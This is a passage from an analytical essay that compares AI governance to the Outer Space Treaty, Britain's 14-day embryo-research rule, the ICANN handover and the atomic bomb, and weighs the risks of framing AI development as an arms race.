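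A writer can still present the treaty as a hopeful story, but an accurate account has to include the fear that preceded it. The Starfish Prime nuclear test had damaged satellites, and the Cuban missile crisis had come close to nuclear war. This makes the treaty an awkward example for anyone who wants to persuade readers without alarming them.

### The suspected Russian weapon

By October 2025, 118 countries had joined the treaty, including all the main space powers, and no country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit since it came into force. There is now serious doubt that this will last. *Keeping Outer Space Nuclear Weapons Free* (Kimball, 2024) described growing concern that Russia was developing a satellite carrying a nuclear explosive to destroy other satellites. Russia denied this. In April 2024, it vetoed a Security Council resolution, proposed by the United States and Japan,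 that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit (Tiido, *Nuclear rattling in space*).

The dispute has since become more urgent. In October 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency published an assessment that Russia is developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO intelligence warns Russia may launch nuclear-armed Sputnik-S satellite in December*. On 23 November three German news organisations reported that Western intelligence had warned in early November about a satellite called Sputnik-S. They said Russia had built it years ago, stored it near Moscow, and could launch it within 60 days of the warnings.

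The arms control scholar Lewis (2026) cautions in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December* that the German reports do not preserve the original wording, so he cannot tell how likely the analysts thought a launch was or how confident they were. The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports "unfounded" (Cook, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*, 2026). The German government said it took them very seriously but saw no immediate threat (The Korea Times, *Fresh reports indicate Russia may deploy a nuclear weapon in space*, 2026).

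If the reports are right, Russia has not yet broken Article IV, which bans placing a nuclear weapon in orbit but not building one and keeping it on the ground. Launching the weapon into orbit would break the treaty unless Russia had already withdrawn, and withdrawal takes effect a year after a country gives notice.

Nuclear weapons in orbit have become more valuable since 1967, and for the first time a party to the treaty may have a strong reason to want them. Tiido puts the number of working satellites at 14,200 in March 2026. The head of US Space Command has estimated that a nuclear explosion would probably disable about a third of those in low orbit within hours or days, and the rest over the following months. Western armed forces depend on satellites more than Russia's do, so Russia might gain a temporary military advantage even if it lost satellites of its own.

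The decision to do without inspection also looks worse now. Porteous argues that modern sensors and spacecraft could check satellites for nuclear material, and that the remaining obstacles are political. She quotes one of Kennedy's advisers, who said there would be reason to worry if 100 to 500 objects appeared in orbit.

### How well it fits AI

The biggest difference between the treaty and AI is demand. The two governments gave up a weapon they had little use for, whereas companies and governments want more capable AI for many purposes. If they stopped, they would lose money and perhaps military strength. A closer match would be an agreement to ban a use of AI that hardly any government wants, such as letting software decide by itself to launch nuclear missiles. Harding's proposal, a ban on autonomous weapons, is harder to achieve because armed forces expect those weapons to help them win.

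The number of parties also matters. In the 1960s two governments controlled almost all access to space, while today several companies in more than one country build advanced AI. A rule like the treaty's Article VI would partly address this by making governments answer for their own companies, so a few governments could in principle bind many developers. This would work less well as more countries became able to build such systems, and it would fail for software that anyone can download and run.

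Weapons in orbit and AI systems pose similar problems for inspectors, though people often contrast visible rocket launches with invisible software. Tracking stations could detect a satellite but not a warhead inside it, much as an inspector could find a large data centre without knowing what kind of AI it was training. The United States could accept that uncertainty because a few hidden bombs would have made little difference to a country that already faced Soviet missiles. But if a single AI system built in secret could cause a catastrophe, governments would need far better inspection than the Outer Space Treaty provides. The treaty is therefore a poor model of enforcement for people who fear human extinction.

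Harding's basic claim still holds. Two rivals with enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other negotiated a binding limit while they were backing opposite sides in a war. The 1963 resolution came during a thaw, but the treaty itself came at one of the worst points of the Vietnam War. Rival powers can therefore agree to limits in the middle of a contest. It is harder to say whether they will keep to a limit once one of them badly wants to break it. If the intelligence reports are accurate, Russia's decision about Sputnik-S will be better evidence on that than anything that happened in 1967.

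## IVF, the Warnock committee and the 14-day rule

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg in a laboratory and placing the resulting embryo in a woman's womb. The British law on IVF came out of a domestic argument among doctors, scientists, religious groups and politicians over what researchers should be free to do. This makes it a closer precedent than a treaty between superpowers for a citizen who wants rules for AI companies. The hardest question was whether scientists should be allowed to experiment on human embryos, including those left over from treatment.

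### From the first birth to the Warnock report

The physiologist Robert Edwards fertilised human eggs in a laboratory in 1969. Two years later he and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe applied to the Medical Research Council, Britain's public funder of medical research, which turned them down. Much of the medical profession thought it unethical to transfer such embryos to the womb without evidence that the children would be healthy, according to *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011). That attitude began to soften only after Louise Brown was born healthy in July 1978.

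*A 14-day limit for bioethics* describes how the public's early excitement about IVF gave way to a more critical mood and calls for tighter oversight. A junior health minister, Lord Glenarthur, later spoke of "some disquiet about where this new technology might lead" (Hansard, 1984).

In July 1982 the government set up an inquiry chaired by Mary Warnock. Its members included doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian. In BioNews' *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14-day rule*, Warnock said that opponents of embryo research would not have trusted a doctor or scientist as chair, because they suspected both of having no regard for morality. The committee spent a year taking evidence, including from people who thought any intervention in starting a family was wrong.

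The government published the committee's report on 18 July 1984, and Hansard (1984) lists its main recommendations. The committee considered IVF and embryo research acceptable under strict controls. Researchers would need a licence and would have to stop research on an embryo by the 14th day after fertilisation. A new independent body, with many members from outside medicine and science, would license and inspect clinics and laboratories.

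Parliament eventually created that body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Baroness Deech, a former chair, told the House of Lords in June 2026 that she had no school qualification in biology, and that her task had been to explain the science and its ethical problems to the public (Hansard, 2026). Her example, like Warnock's, supports Harding's claim that people without technical training can help govern a technology.

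### How the 14-day limit worked

On about the fifteenth day, an embryo forms the *primitive streak*, a structure that appears as its cells start to separate into the layers that build the body. Until then, the embryo can still split into twins or merge with another, so it is hard to call it one individual. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* explains that the streak also marks the first step towards a brain and spinal cord. The law Parliament passed in 1990 bans research on an embryo after 14 days or once the streak appears, whichever comes first.

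Warnock's committee did not invent the limit. An American government ethics board had proposed it in 1979, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*

Scientists had some reason to call the 14-day limit arbitrary. Embryos develop continuously and at different speeds, and biology does not settle which stage matters morally. Someone who thinks a person exists from fertilisation would forbid embryo research altogether, while someone who cares only about the capacity to feel pain would allow it for much longer than 14 days. Many supporters of the research wanted it to continue for as long as was technically possible.

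Warnock partly agreed with them. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying the number was "not arbitrary in the sense that we drew it out of a hat". The committee had a biological reason to stop at around two weeks, and it chose an exact number so that the limit could be enforced, much as a country picks an exact voting age. Warnock told BioNews that a limit defined by a stage of development would have failed, whereas "everybody can count up to 14, and everybody can keep a record."

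The limit also required researchers to give up almost nothing. HFEA's *The regulation of scientific developments part 2* (2022), a discussion paper, calls it "in one sense theoretical", because in the 1980s nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for 14 days. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit similarly required little sacrifice.

### The attempt to ban embryo research

The committee's clear 14-day limit did not persuade Parliament. When the Lords debated the report on 31 October 1984, and the Commons on 23 November, most of those who spoke firmly opposed embryo research. The Earl of Halsbury called it "murder in a moral sense".

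Theodosiou and Johnson found a memo that an official at the Medical Research Council wrote six days after the Lords debate. The official reported that the council's advisers wanted to set up voluntary licensing with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The official added that Norman Fowler, the minister in charge of health, was worried about pressure for a moratorium and seemed likely to ask urgently for self-regulation. Meanwhile, three Cambridge researchers who had just begun a five-year programme of embryo research started lobbying MPs and writing to newspapers.

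On 5 December the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill to ban the creation or use of human embryos for any purpose except to help an infertile woman become pregnant. The Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66 in February 1985. Fewer than half of all MPs voted, but the margin still alarmed scientists. In March the council and the Royal College formally set up their licensing authority. Powell's bill ran out of parliamentary time in June.

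Researchers now faced a choice between research up to 14 days under licence and possibly no research at all. They would lose little by accepting the limit, since they could not yet culture embryos for 14 days. By July 1985 the campaigners were meeting as the "Warnock Legislation Group", which suggests how far they had come to see the report as their best protection.

The threat of a ban also changed what scientists promised about preimplantation genetic diagnosis, which means testing an embryo for inherited disease before placing it in the womb. The biologist Anne McLaren, a member of Warnock's committee, wrote in mid-1984 that the technique could "only be considered as a last resort". In March 1985, a month after the vote on Powell's bill, she and a colleague wrote in *Nature* that the means to do it were "just around the corner".

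This message was effective. In a poll that April, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when interviewers asked whether people would favour it if it helped eliminate genetic diseases. A briefing that campaigners sent to every MP in 1988 gave five lines to infertility treatment and 28 to preventing disability. Five days before the decisive Commons vote in 1990, a team led by the fertility specialist Robert Winston announced the first pregnancy after such a test.

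McLaren's forecast therefore came true, though five years may be longer than "just around the corner" suggests. But a reader in 1985 could not have known whether new evidence or the threat to her field had changed her mind. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that the threat stimulated the research itself, because Powell challenged scientists to show what his bill would prevent. Johnson was one of the three Cambridge campaigners, so the article is partly a participant's account, though it draws on extensive archives.

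Other participants remember different causes. Warnock thought the 14-day limit was the only reason the proposals got through Parliament, while Winston thought his team's announcement had decisively changed MPs' opinions. The limit can hardly be the whole explanation, because her committee had already proposed it when the Commons voted for a ban in 1985. It probably mattered more once MPs had a medical reason to permit some research and needed a limit on it.

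The resulting Act of 1990 made it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. The HFEA began work in 1991 and was the world's first regulator of its kind, according to HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026).

Worst-case framing can help produce a moderate rule that later serves as a constructive precedent, even when the people using it want something much stricter. Opponents of embryo research spoke of murder, and one MP warned of "a Frankenstein monster". They did not get their ban, but they made one seem likely enough that researchers accepted licences and inspections. For the same thing to happen with AI, companies would have to believe that a legislature might stop their work.

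The BCG Henderson Institute interview credits Britain's success to "depoliticizing the technology". That is true only in the sense that the issue divided MPs within parties more than between them, and that after 1990 a regulator handled decisions that would otherwise have gone back to Parliament. The settlement followed six years of intensely political campaigning.

### The limit since 1990

*How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* found a version of the rule in almost every country whose regulations specifically permit embryo research. The rule faced its first real test in 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, up from about seven. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* explains that the British team had to stop before the limit by law, while the American team did so to follow an international norm. That both teams stopped is better evidence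 of restraint than the previous quarter of a century, when nobody could keep embryos alive long enough to break the rule.

Scientists have kept to the limit while pressing to change it. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence laboratories worldwide, stated the 14-day limit explicitly in 2016. In 2021 it called instead for public discussion of longer experiments, which countries could consider case by case if the experiments had broad public support and were legal (*Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*).

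In November 2024 the HFEA recommended that Parliament let researchers apply, case by case, to study embryos for up to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Scientists hope that studying embryos for the extra two weeks will help explain miscarriages and congenital disorders.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research body, began a review of the rule in 2025. It published two interim papers that November, brought together more than 100 members of the public in 2026 to discuss the options, and planned a final report for the autumn. In early December the council still presented the rule's future as an open question on its *Public dialogue* page. In the June 2026 Lords debate, Deech suggested giving ministers a power to extend the limit without a new Act. A minister said in July that the government was considering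 a range of fertility law reforms (Westminster Brief's *IVF Treatment*), but the limit remains 14 days.

Opponents see the proposed extension as a broken bargain. The anti-abortion group Right To Life UK complains that the HFEA proposed opening the way to a longer limit despite overwhelming opposition in its own consultation. The HFEA has cited other evidence that the public would support an extension if it were strictly regulated. These claims could both be true, since open consultations tend to attract people with strong views. Warnock, who died in 2019, also hoped the limit would stay. Much of its value came from being simple and fixed, and doubling it soon after scientists reached it would give people less reason to trust the next limit.

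Scientists can now grow stem cells into structures that mimic an embryo and use them to study early development. The 14-day limit does not cover these structures, and British law has no specific rules for them, but a voluntary code has applied to them since 2024. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) revised its guidelines on them in 2025, but Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, argue that it is still unclear which structures count as embryo models.

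Any limit on AI that is easy to measure could run into the same problem. Regulators could cap the computing power a company can use to train a model, and inspectors could check the amount used. But the cap would lose its purpose as developers learned to build equally capable models with less.

### The argument from time

Twelve years passed between Louise Brown's birth and the Act. The government took four years to set up the committee, the committee took two to report, and Parliament took another six to pass a law. Critics of the comparison with AI argue that no government will have that long to legislate.

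The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced a reasoning test of the same name, made up of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The leading AI models scored under 1% at the time. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). This rise took eight months, about as long as British scientists took to get from the Warnock report to a voluntary licensing authority.

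A score on one test does not measure danger, and AI systems can improve faster on a particular test than they do in general. But AI still differs clearly from embryo research. Parliament was twelve years late in regulating IVF, but it set the 14-day limit 26 years before anyone came close to reaching it. If a legislature set a comparable limit on AI capabilities, developers could exceed it before the bill became law.

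Britain had some rules well before the twelve years were up. The Medical Research Council had published a policy on embryo research by 1982, and voluntary licensing began less than seven years after the first IVF birth. Governments could do the same with AI, adopting provisional rules quickly and a permanent law later. But the British researchers who accepted voluntary rules were a fairly small group, as with the Asilomar pause, and they feared that Parliament would otherwise stop them.

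Harding replies that slow deliberation can be a strength, and the British case gives her some support. If Parliament had acted on its first reaction, it would probably have banned the research in 1985. The extra years gave opponents a hearing and scientists time to demonstrate a medical benefit, and the resulting system has lasted for more than 35 years. A rushed law might not have lasted past the next election.

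The same slowness makes the system hard to reform. About 6,000 patients had IVF in 1991 and more than 52,000 did in 2023, and most treatment is now private. The HFEA says the way it regulates has not changed since 1990. It can suspend a clinic's licence but cannot fine it, and it has no authority over many online services. It published proposals for reform in 2023, and three years later the government was still considering them. Winston told the Lords in June 2026 that the regulator was "no longer fit for purpose" and that specialists abroad laughed at it. He may have been too harsh, since he also blamed a hostile HFEA inspection for driving his closest colleague out of embryo research, and another peer in the debate called the HFEA the world's "gold standard".

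Harding's reply also assumes that harm arrives gradually, and that people notice it and can stop or repair it before it becomes overwhelming. IVF mostly fits this description. A careless clinic harms its own patients, and a regulator can close it before the same thing happens elsewhere. Many harms from AI are similar. If a company's hiring software discriminates against women, a court can order the company to stop using it and to compensate the applicants, even if the case takes years.

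Even with IVF, patience seemed reasonable mainly to people who did not believe that embryo research was killing. To those who did, each year of deliberation meant more deaths that no later law could undo. Writers who expect AI to cause human extinction are in a similar position, because they think there may be no chance to correct a mistake. Learning that Britain took twelve years to reach a good compromise will not reassure them unless they have reason to believe there will be as much time to decide about AI.

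## The internet and ICANN

The United States promised to give up its oversight of internet addresses in about two years but took eighteen, six more than Britain took to settle its law on embryo research. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which now manages the addresses, is the success in Harding's account of the internet. Much of the rest of that account is about surveillance and commerce, so it is the hardest of her histories to classify.

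### From Jon Postel to ICANN

Every computer on the internet has a number, such as 98.37.241.30, that other machines use to reach it. The *domain name system* lets people type a name instead and looks up the number for them. The lookup starts from the end of the name. To find a university's number, a computer first finds out which machines list the names ending in .edu, then gets the number from them. The root is the master directory of endings such as .edu, .com and .uk. In 1998 thirteen servers held copies of it.

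The system is reliable only if everyone uses the same root. With two rival roots, the same name could lead one customer to a bank and another to a fraudster.

For most of the internet's early history, the computer scientist Jon Postel kept these records. He began the job as a graduate student in Los Angeles and continued it for decades under contracts with the US Defense Department. His authority rested largely on trust. Early in 1998 he emailed several people who ran root servers and asked them to take their data from a different machine, and they did. "He is the authority here," one of them told a reporter, in an article that Domain Mondo (2015) quotes. The US Commerce Department, which Postel had not consulted, asked for the change to be reversed.

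By then this informal arrangement was drawing complaints. NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a policy statement from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reports that customers disliked the lack of competition in registering names, trademark owners were in disputes with people who had registered their brands, and a growing share of users lived outside the United States and wanted a say. An earlier plan for reform had failed, partly because critics thought engineers had dominated it and businesses had too little influence.

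NTIA decided to hand the job to a private non-profit corporation, and ICANN was founded in September 1998. Postel died the following month, aged 55.

*Internet Governance and the Domain Name System* (Kruger, 2015) describes how ICANN works. Engineers, companies, users and other interested groups develop policies by consensus and send them to an international board. Governments sit on a committee whose advice the board must consider but can reject. ICANN enforces many of its rules through contracts with the companies that sell domain names and maintain the lists of them. It has no police or courts of its own, but hardly anyone can reach a website whose ending is missing from the root.

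### The promise to withdraw

In 1998 NTIA wrote that the government hoped to complete its withdrawal before 2000. It set 30 September 2000 as the latest date, provided ICANN was stable by then.

The dates give little support to the idea that the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused the delay, though a reader might assume so because Harding divides her history of the internet at the attacks. A year before them, ICANN (2000) announced an extension of up to twelve months because it had not finished several tasks, such as holding a vote of internet users to choose some of its directors. Its president expected to need no more extensions, but its board approved another on 10 September 2001, according to ICANN's *MoU with U.S. Department of Commerce and Root-Server CRADA* (2001).

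The attacks changed ICANN's priorities. It decided to devote its next board meeting to security, and Commerce Secretary Evans (2001) wrote to offer his support. But when the Commerce Department granted another extension in 2002, an official said the department was "frankly disappointed" with ICANN (Times Higher Education's *US DoC and ICANN Amend their Internet Domain Name System Management Agreement* (2002)).

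In June 2005 the government abandoned the promise altogether, announcing in NTIA's *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005) that it would "maintain its historic role" in approving changes to the root. It cited the internet's security and importance to the world economy, and did not mention terrorism. Fear of another attack may have hardened officials' attitudes, but eWeek's *ICANN Tethered*, written as President Bush took office, reported that people were already asking whether the government had ever meant to give up the root.

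### Dubai, Snowden and the handover

The United States exercised very little control in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016) describes NTIA's part in changing the root as clerical, and notes that NTIA never refused a change that ICANN requested. But the United States was the only government that could, in principle, step in if something went badly wrong at ICANN.

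Other governments resented this. In December 2012 they met in Dubai to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and Sudan proposed giving states a sovereign right to make policy on internet governance and to manage names and numbers. They withdrew the proposal, but the conference adopted a non-binding resolution that all governments should have an equal role. The United States refused to sign the treaty, partly because of that resolution, but 89 of the 144 eligible countries signed. ICANN carried on as before.

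Six months later, Edward Snowden began to reveal how extensively American intelligence agencies were monitoring the internet. His revelations made it much harder to believe the United States' claim to be the internet's neutral guardian. In October 2013 the heads of ICANN and other technical organisations met in Montevideo. Kruger recounts that they warned that surveillance had undermined users' trust and called for a faster move to a system in which all governments took part as equals. The next day ICANN's president met the president of Brazil, who announced an international conference on the subject.

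In March 2014 the US government said it would give up its role if ICANN's participants could agree on a suitable plan. It ruled out any plan that put governments in charge. The disclosures seem to have revived a promise that the government had dropped in 2005, though they were not the only reason for the decision, since the dispute at Dubai had been building for years.

Many members of Congress objected that authoritarian governments would gain influence over the internet. For two years running, Congress barred NTIA from spending money to give up its role. Meanwhile, 30 people representing 13 groups with a stake in the internet coordinated a plan, and ICANN rewrote its bylaws. Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill to block the handover and held a hearing in September 2016. There, NTIA's head, Strickling (2016), argued that completing the handover would keep the internet stable, secure and open.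 Four states sued, but a federal judge refused to intervene. The spending ban ended with the fiscal year on 30 September 2016, and the contract with ICANN expired as the next fiscal year began (Henderson (2016), in *18 Years in the Making*).

Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* summarises Milton Mueller's history of ICANN. Mueller, a political scientist who took part in many of these debates, calls the result a "moderately happy ending". After Russia invaded Ukraine, ICANN refused to remove Russian domain names from the internet, which Mueller takes as evidence of its neutrality. He also criticises its slow policymaking and the attempted sale of the registry that runs .org.

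The United States gave up a power it had never used to refuse anything. Similarly, the superpowers gave up a weapon they hardly wanted, and British scientists accepted a limit they could not yet reach. Even so, the American handover took eighteen years and needed a scandal to bring it about.

### What ICANN left out

In 1998 some members of the public asked NTIA to add human rights and free speech to the principles behind ICANN. NTIA declined, saying its policy covered only names and addresses and was not a system of internet "governance". ICANN's narrow task left the internet's worst problems to others, but it probably also helped ICANN succeed, because people who disagreed about almost everything else online still needed the same directory.

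One of those problems began with privatisation. The US government had paid for much of the early internet, including a national network run by the National Science Foundation. In 1992 Congress authorised the foundation to allow commercial activity on that network, and within a few years private companies had replaced it. Ordinary citizens had little say in this, although it mattered far more to them than how names were managed. ICANN's design, by contrast, attracted more than 1,000 public comments.

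Many of the companies that followed offered free services and sold advertising. They earned more when they held users' attention longer and knew more about them. Social media grew up on this model, and the technology critic Tristan Harris now uses social media as a warning about AI. Governments also found the internet convenient for surveillance because it carried so much of people's private lives.

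All this would have been hard to prevent in 1992, when few people could have described a social media feed, let alone written sensible rules for one. Chesterman cites a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980, that a new technology is easy to control while nobody knows what harm it will do, but hard to control by the time the harm is clear.

No body like ICANN governs what people and companies do online. After terrorists attacked Paris in November 2015, Kruger noted that no international organisation had the authority to remove terrorist material from the internet. This is only partly a failure, because an organisation able to delete terrorist videos everywhere could also delete political dissent, and some of the governments at Dubai would have welcomed that power.

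### Where the story starts and stops

ICANN's history supports quite different lessons depending on when the writer ends it.

| The account ends in | Final event | Lesson a reader might draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | ICANN begins work, and the US government promises to withdraw | Governments will give up power over a technology |
| 2005 | The US government decides to keep its role | Governments break such promises |
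| 2012 | The Dubai conference ends in division | Rival states cannot agree on who should govern a shared technology |
| 2016 | The US government gives up its role | Patient negotiation works in the end |

Every sentence in all four accounts could be accurate. The year 2012 is a worse stopping point than 2016 only because a writer now knows what happened next.

The scope of the account matters at least as much. The management of internet names and addresses from 1998 to 2016 is a constructive precedent, with conflict, setbacks and a working result, whereas the history of the whole internet from the early 1990s to Snowden's disclosures is a warning, in which an open network becomes a means of surveillance and a market for attention. Harding includes both, but a writer who borrowed only her account of ICANN would present a much more hopeful picture of how societies handled the internet than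 the evidence supports.

The two accounts are also hard to separate because Snowden's disclosures, which belong to the warning, helped bring about the handover that gives the precedent its happy ending. An account of ICANN that left them out would make the handover look like the result of patient committee work alone.

The choice of where to end the account also affects Harding's other examples. An account of embryo research that stopped in February 1985 would end with MPs voting overwhelmingly for a ban. An account of the Outer Space Treaty that stopped in 1967 would end with a triumph, while one that continued to the present would end with warnings that Russia may put a nuclear weapon in orbit. Choosing the end point can be a form of selection on the outcome within a single case. It is harder to spot than leaving a case out, because readers may notice that a book contains no failures but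 are less likely to ask what happened the year after a chapter ends.

A writer can reduce the problem by bringing each history up to the present or explaining why it stops earlier. It seems best to choose the scope of the comparison based on the AI policy under discussion. ICANN is a reasonable comparison for a proposal that developers agree on a technical standard, such as a common way to identify AI agents online. For a proposal to limit what companies may build or how they may make money, the parts of the internet that ICANN never governed are a closer comparison.

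### Why restraining AI developers is harder

The Morning Star reviewer wrote that Harding's comparison has "least obvious traction" for the internet. The reviewer's reason was ICANN's narrow remit, but the incentives also differ.

People who run parts of the internet want to stay on the common root because they would lose by leaving it. In the 1990s several groups set up rival systems with their own domain endings, but only a small fraction of internet users could see them. A name is of little use if most people cannot reach it, so nobody had to punish the groups.

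A developer that breaks a limit on AI while its rivals hold back could gain by having the most capable system on the market. The table gives invented scores for how well one participant, A, does in each situation.

| What A and B do | Score for A on the internet | Score for A under an AI limit |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the common rule | 10 | 6 |
| A breaks it and B keeps to it | 2 | 8 |
| A keeps to it and B breaks it | 2 | 1 |
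| Both break it | 1 | 3 |

On the internet, A does best by keeping to the rule whatever B does, but under the AI limit A does best by breaking the limit. A then scores 8 instead of 6 if B keeps to the limit, and 3 instead of 1 if B breaks it. B faces the same scores, so both break the limit and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An organisation that only helps people coordinate cannot solve it, because the participants also need inspection and penalties.

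Governments can face the same problem. Chesterman observes that most states outside the European Union have been wary of passing new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere.

The scores depend on how dangerous AI is to its developer. Suppose breaking the limit alone is so risky that A's score for it falls from 8 to 4. A would then keep to the limit if it trusted B to do the same, but would still break it if it expected B to. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, including its developers, should therefore see the problem as somewhat closer to ICANN's than someone who thinks the winner of a race would get rich. But the danger helps only if the developers believe in it too, and each would still want proof that the others were keeping to the limit.

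The US government controlled the root from the start and could decide to hand it to a private body, whereas AI companies already hold most of the power in their field, and rules would have to take some of it away. Chesterman notes that the research behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but that by 2022, according to one count, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models. AI also has no equivalent of the root, a single list that a product must be on to be useful. Advanced computer chips may come closest, because developers need large numbers of them and few companies can make them.

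Mueller draws a more hopeful lesson for AI. He warns that states tend to turn technologies into weapons or surveillance tools, and suggests looking at industry self-regulation and bodies like ICANN before giving governments more control. Snowden's disclosures are good evidence for his warning, but they don't show that companies will restrain themselves when doing so costs them money. The companies that built their business on attention mostly did not restrain themselves.

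## The atomic bomb and the arms race as comparisons for AI

Harding wrote her book partly to displace the comparison with the atomic bomb, which is hard to do because the comparison makes a good story. In 1938 two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission. A few physicists saw that it might make a bomb possible, the US government paid for the work because it feared Nazi Germany would build one first, and within seven years the new weapon had destroyed two Japanese cities. Writers on AI can find a present-day match for every part of this story: a handful of brilliant researchers, a sudden gain in power, a rival state and the prospect of mass death.

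*Narrative and nuclear weapons politics* argues that the story of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, has become a creation story that has meaning far beyond the United States. Some writers already compare people in AI to those in the Manhattan Project. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) regrets that the pioneer who might have been AI's J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the bomb's design, "sold out cheaply to Google".

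### Three uses of the bomb

Writers use the bomb to support three separate claims, and a reader can accept one without the others.

The atomic bomb can be used to illustrate how dangerous AI could become. In 2023, for instance, AI experts signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. This comparison holds only if AI threatens a similar number of lives, but the two technologies can differ in almost every other way.

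People who cite the atomic bomb as a reason to win a race imply that whoever builds advanced AI first will dominate everyone else. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at most mental tasks. In this version of the comparison, the worst outcome is that China builds AGI first.

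Nuclear arms control suggests that rivals can agree on limits. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, Röhrlich recounts how Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating AI. Comparisons between AI and the bomb are worst-case framing only when they make claims about danger or about winning an arms race. The inspectors and treaties that followed the bomb are a constructive, though incomplete, precedent.

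A reader who learns that AI is as dangerous as the bomb may decide that governments should limit it, or that their own government should build it first, and the writer cannot choose which. In *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*, Joel Khalili (2026) of WIRED reports Harding's description of the second reaction. She said that talk of an AI arms race came partly from a sincere belief that the technology would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so democracies should control it.

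### The argument for winning

There is a serious case for racing. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use the time to make its systems safe. One model of technology races gives his argument some support. Hatz reports that races in the model are particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched, presumably because neither can pause without falling behind. The AI company Anthropic said in May 2026 that American policymakers should try to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China.

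Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that Aschenbrenner takes for granted that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that American leaders would then use their lead to work on safety. But the Trump administration has promised "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for whether such a system would be aligned. A monopoly could also help a dictator at home.

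The history of the bomb suggests that a lead is also hard to keep. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its extraordinary secrecy. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who concludes from this that rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader whatever security measures it took, leaving the leader little time for last-minute safety work.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the United States could lose, it could provoke a war, or it could build something that nobody controls. The country that won the race to the atomic bomb could control its weapon, but the winner of a race to an uncontrollable AI would share the fate of the losers. The more seriously a writer takes human extinction, the less sense it makes to urge anyone to race. But Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control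 over AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

### How talk of a race could start one

*Arms race framing* describes AI development as a contest between rival states that one side must win. The most sustained criticism of it is *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), an anthology that grew out of a meeting in Cambridge that January. According to its publisher, the Bennett School of Public Policy, the essays focus less on whether the framing is accurate than on how it can become self-fulfilling.

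The process would begin with a belief that the rival will not stop. That belief is common in Washington, where President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues find that China, at least in public, does not obviously talk or act as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a harsher judgement, that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

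Leaders who hold this belief come to see restraint as defeat. In an essay quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Harding argues that in a race with no visible end, each side will refuse to ease off or do anything that might benefit a competitor. There is good evidence that leaders reason this way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation and not to burden developers with European-style rules. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of powerful AI models, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. He signed a weaker version in June.

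Cooperation is lost next. A government that thinks it is in a race has little reason to share safety research, since a rival might learn something useful from it, and more reason to keep its own work secret. Harding told Khalili that cooperation, like a muscle, withers if nobody uses it.

Finally, the rival sees all this and does the same, so the belief becomes true even if it was false at the start. This step has the least evidence behind it. Rendall and colleagues say only that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. Ferguson quotes an article in which China's head of state security called for "special protection of national strategic assets", and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Both are consistent with China reacting to American talk, but it could also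 be reacting to American restrictions on chip sales, which would alarm it however anyone described them.

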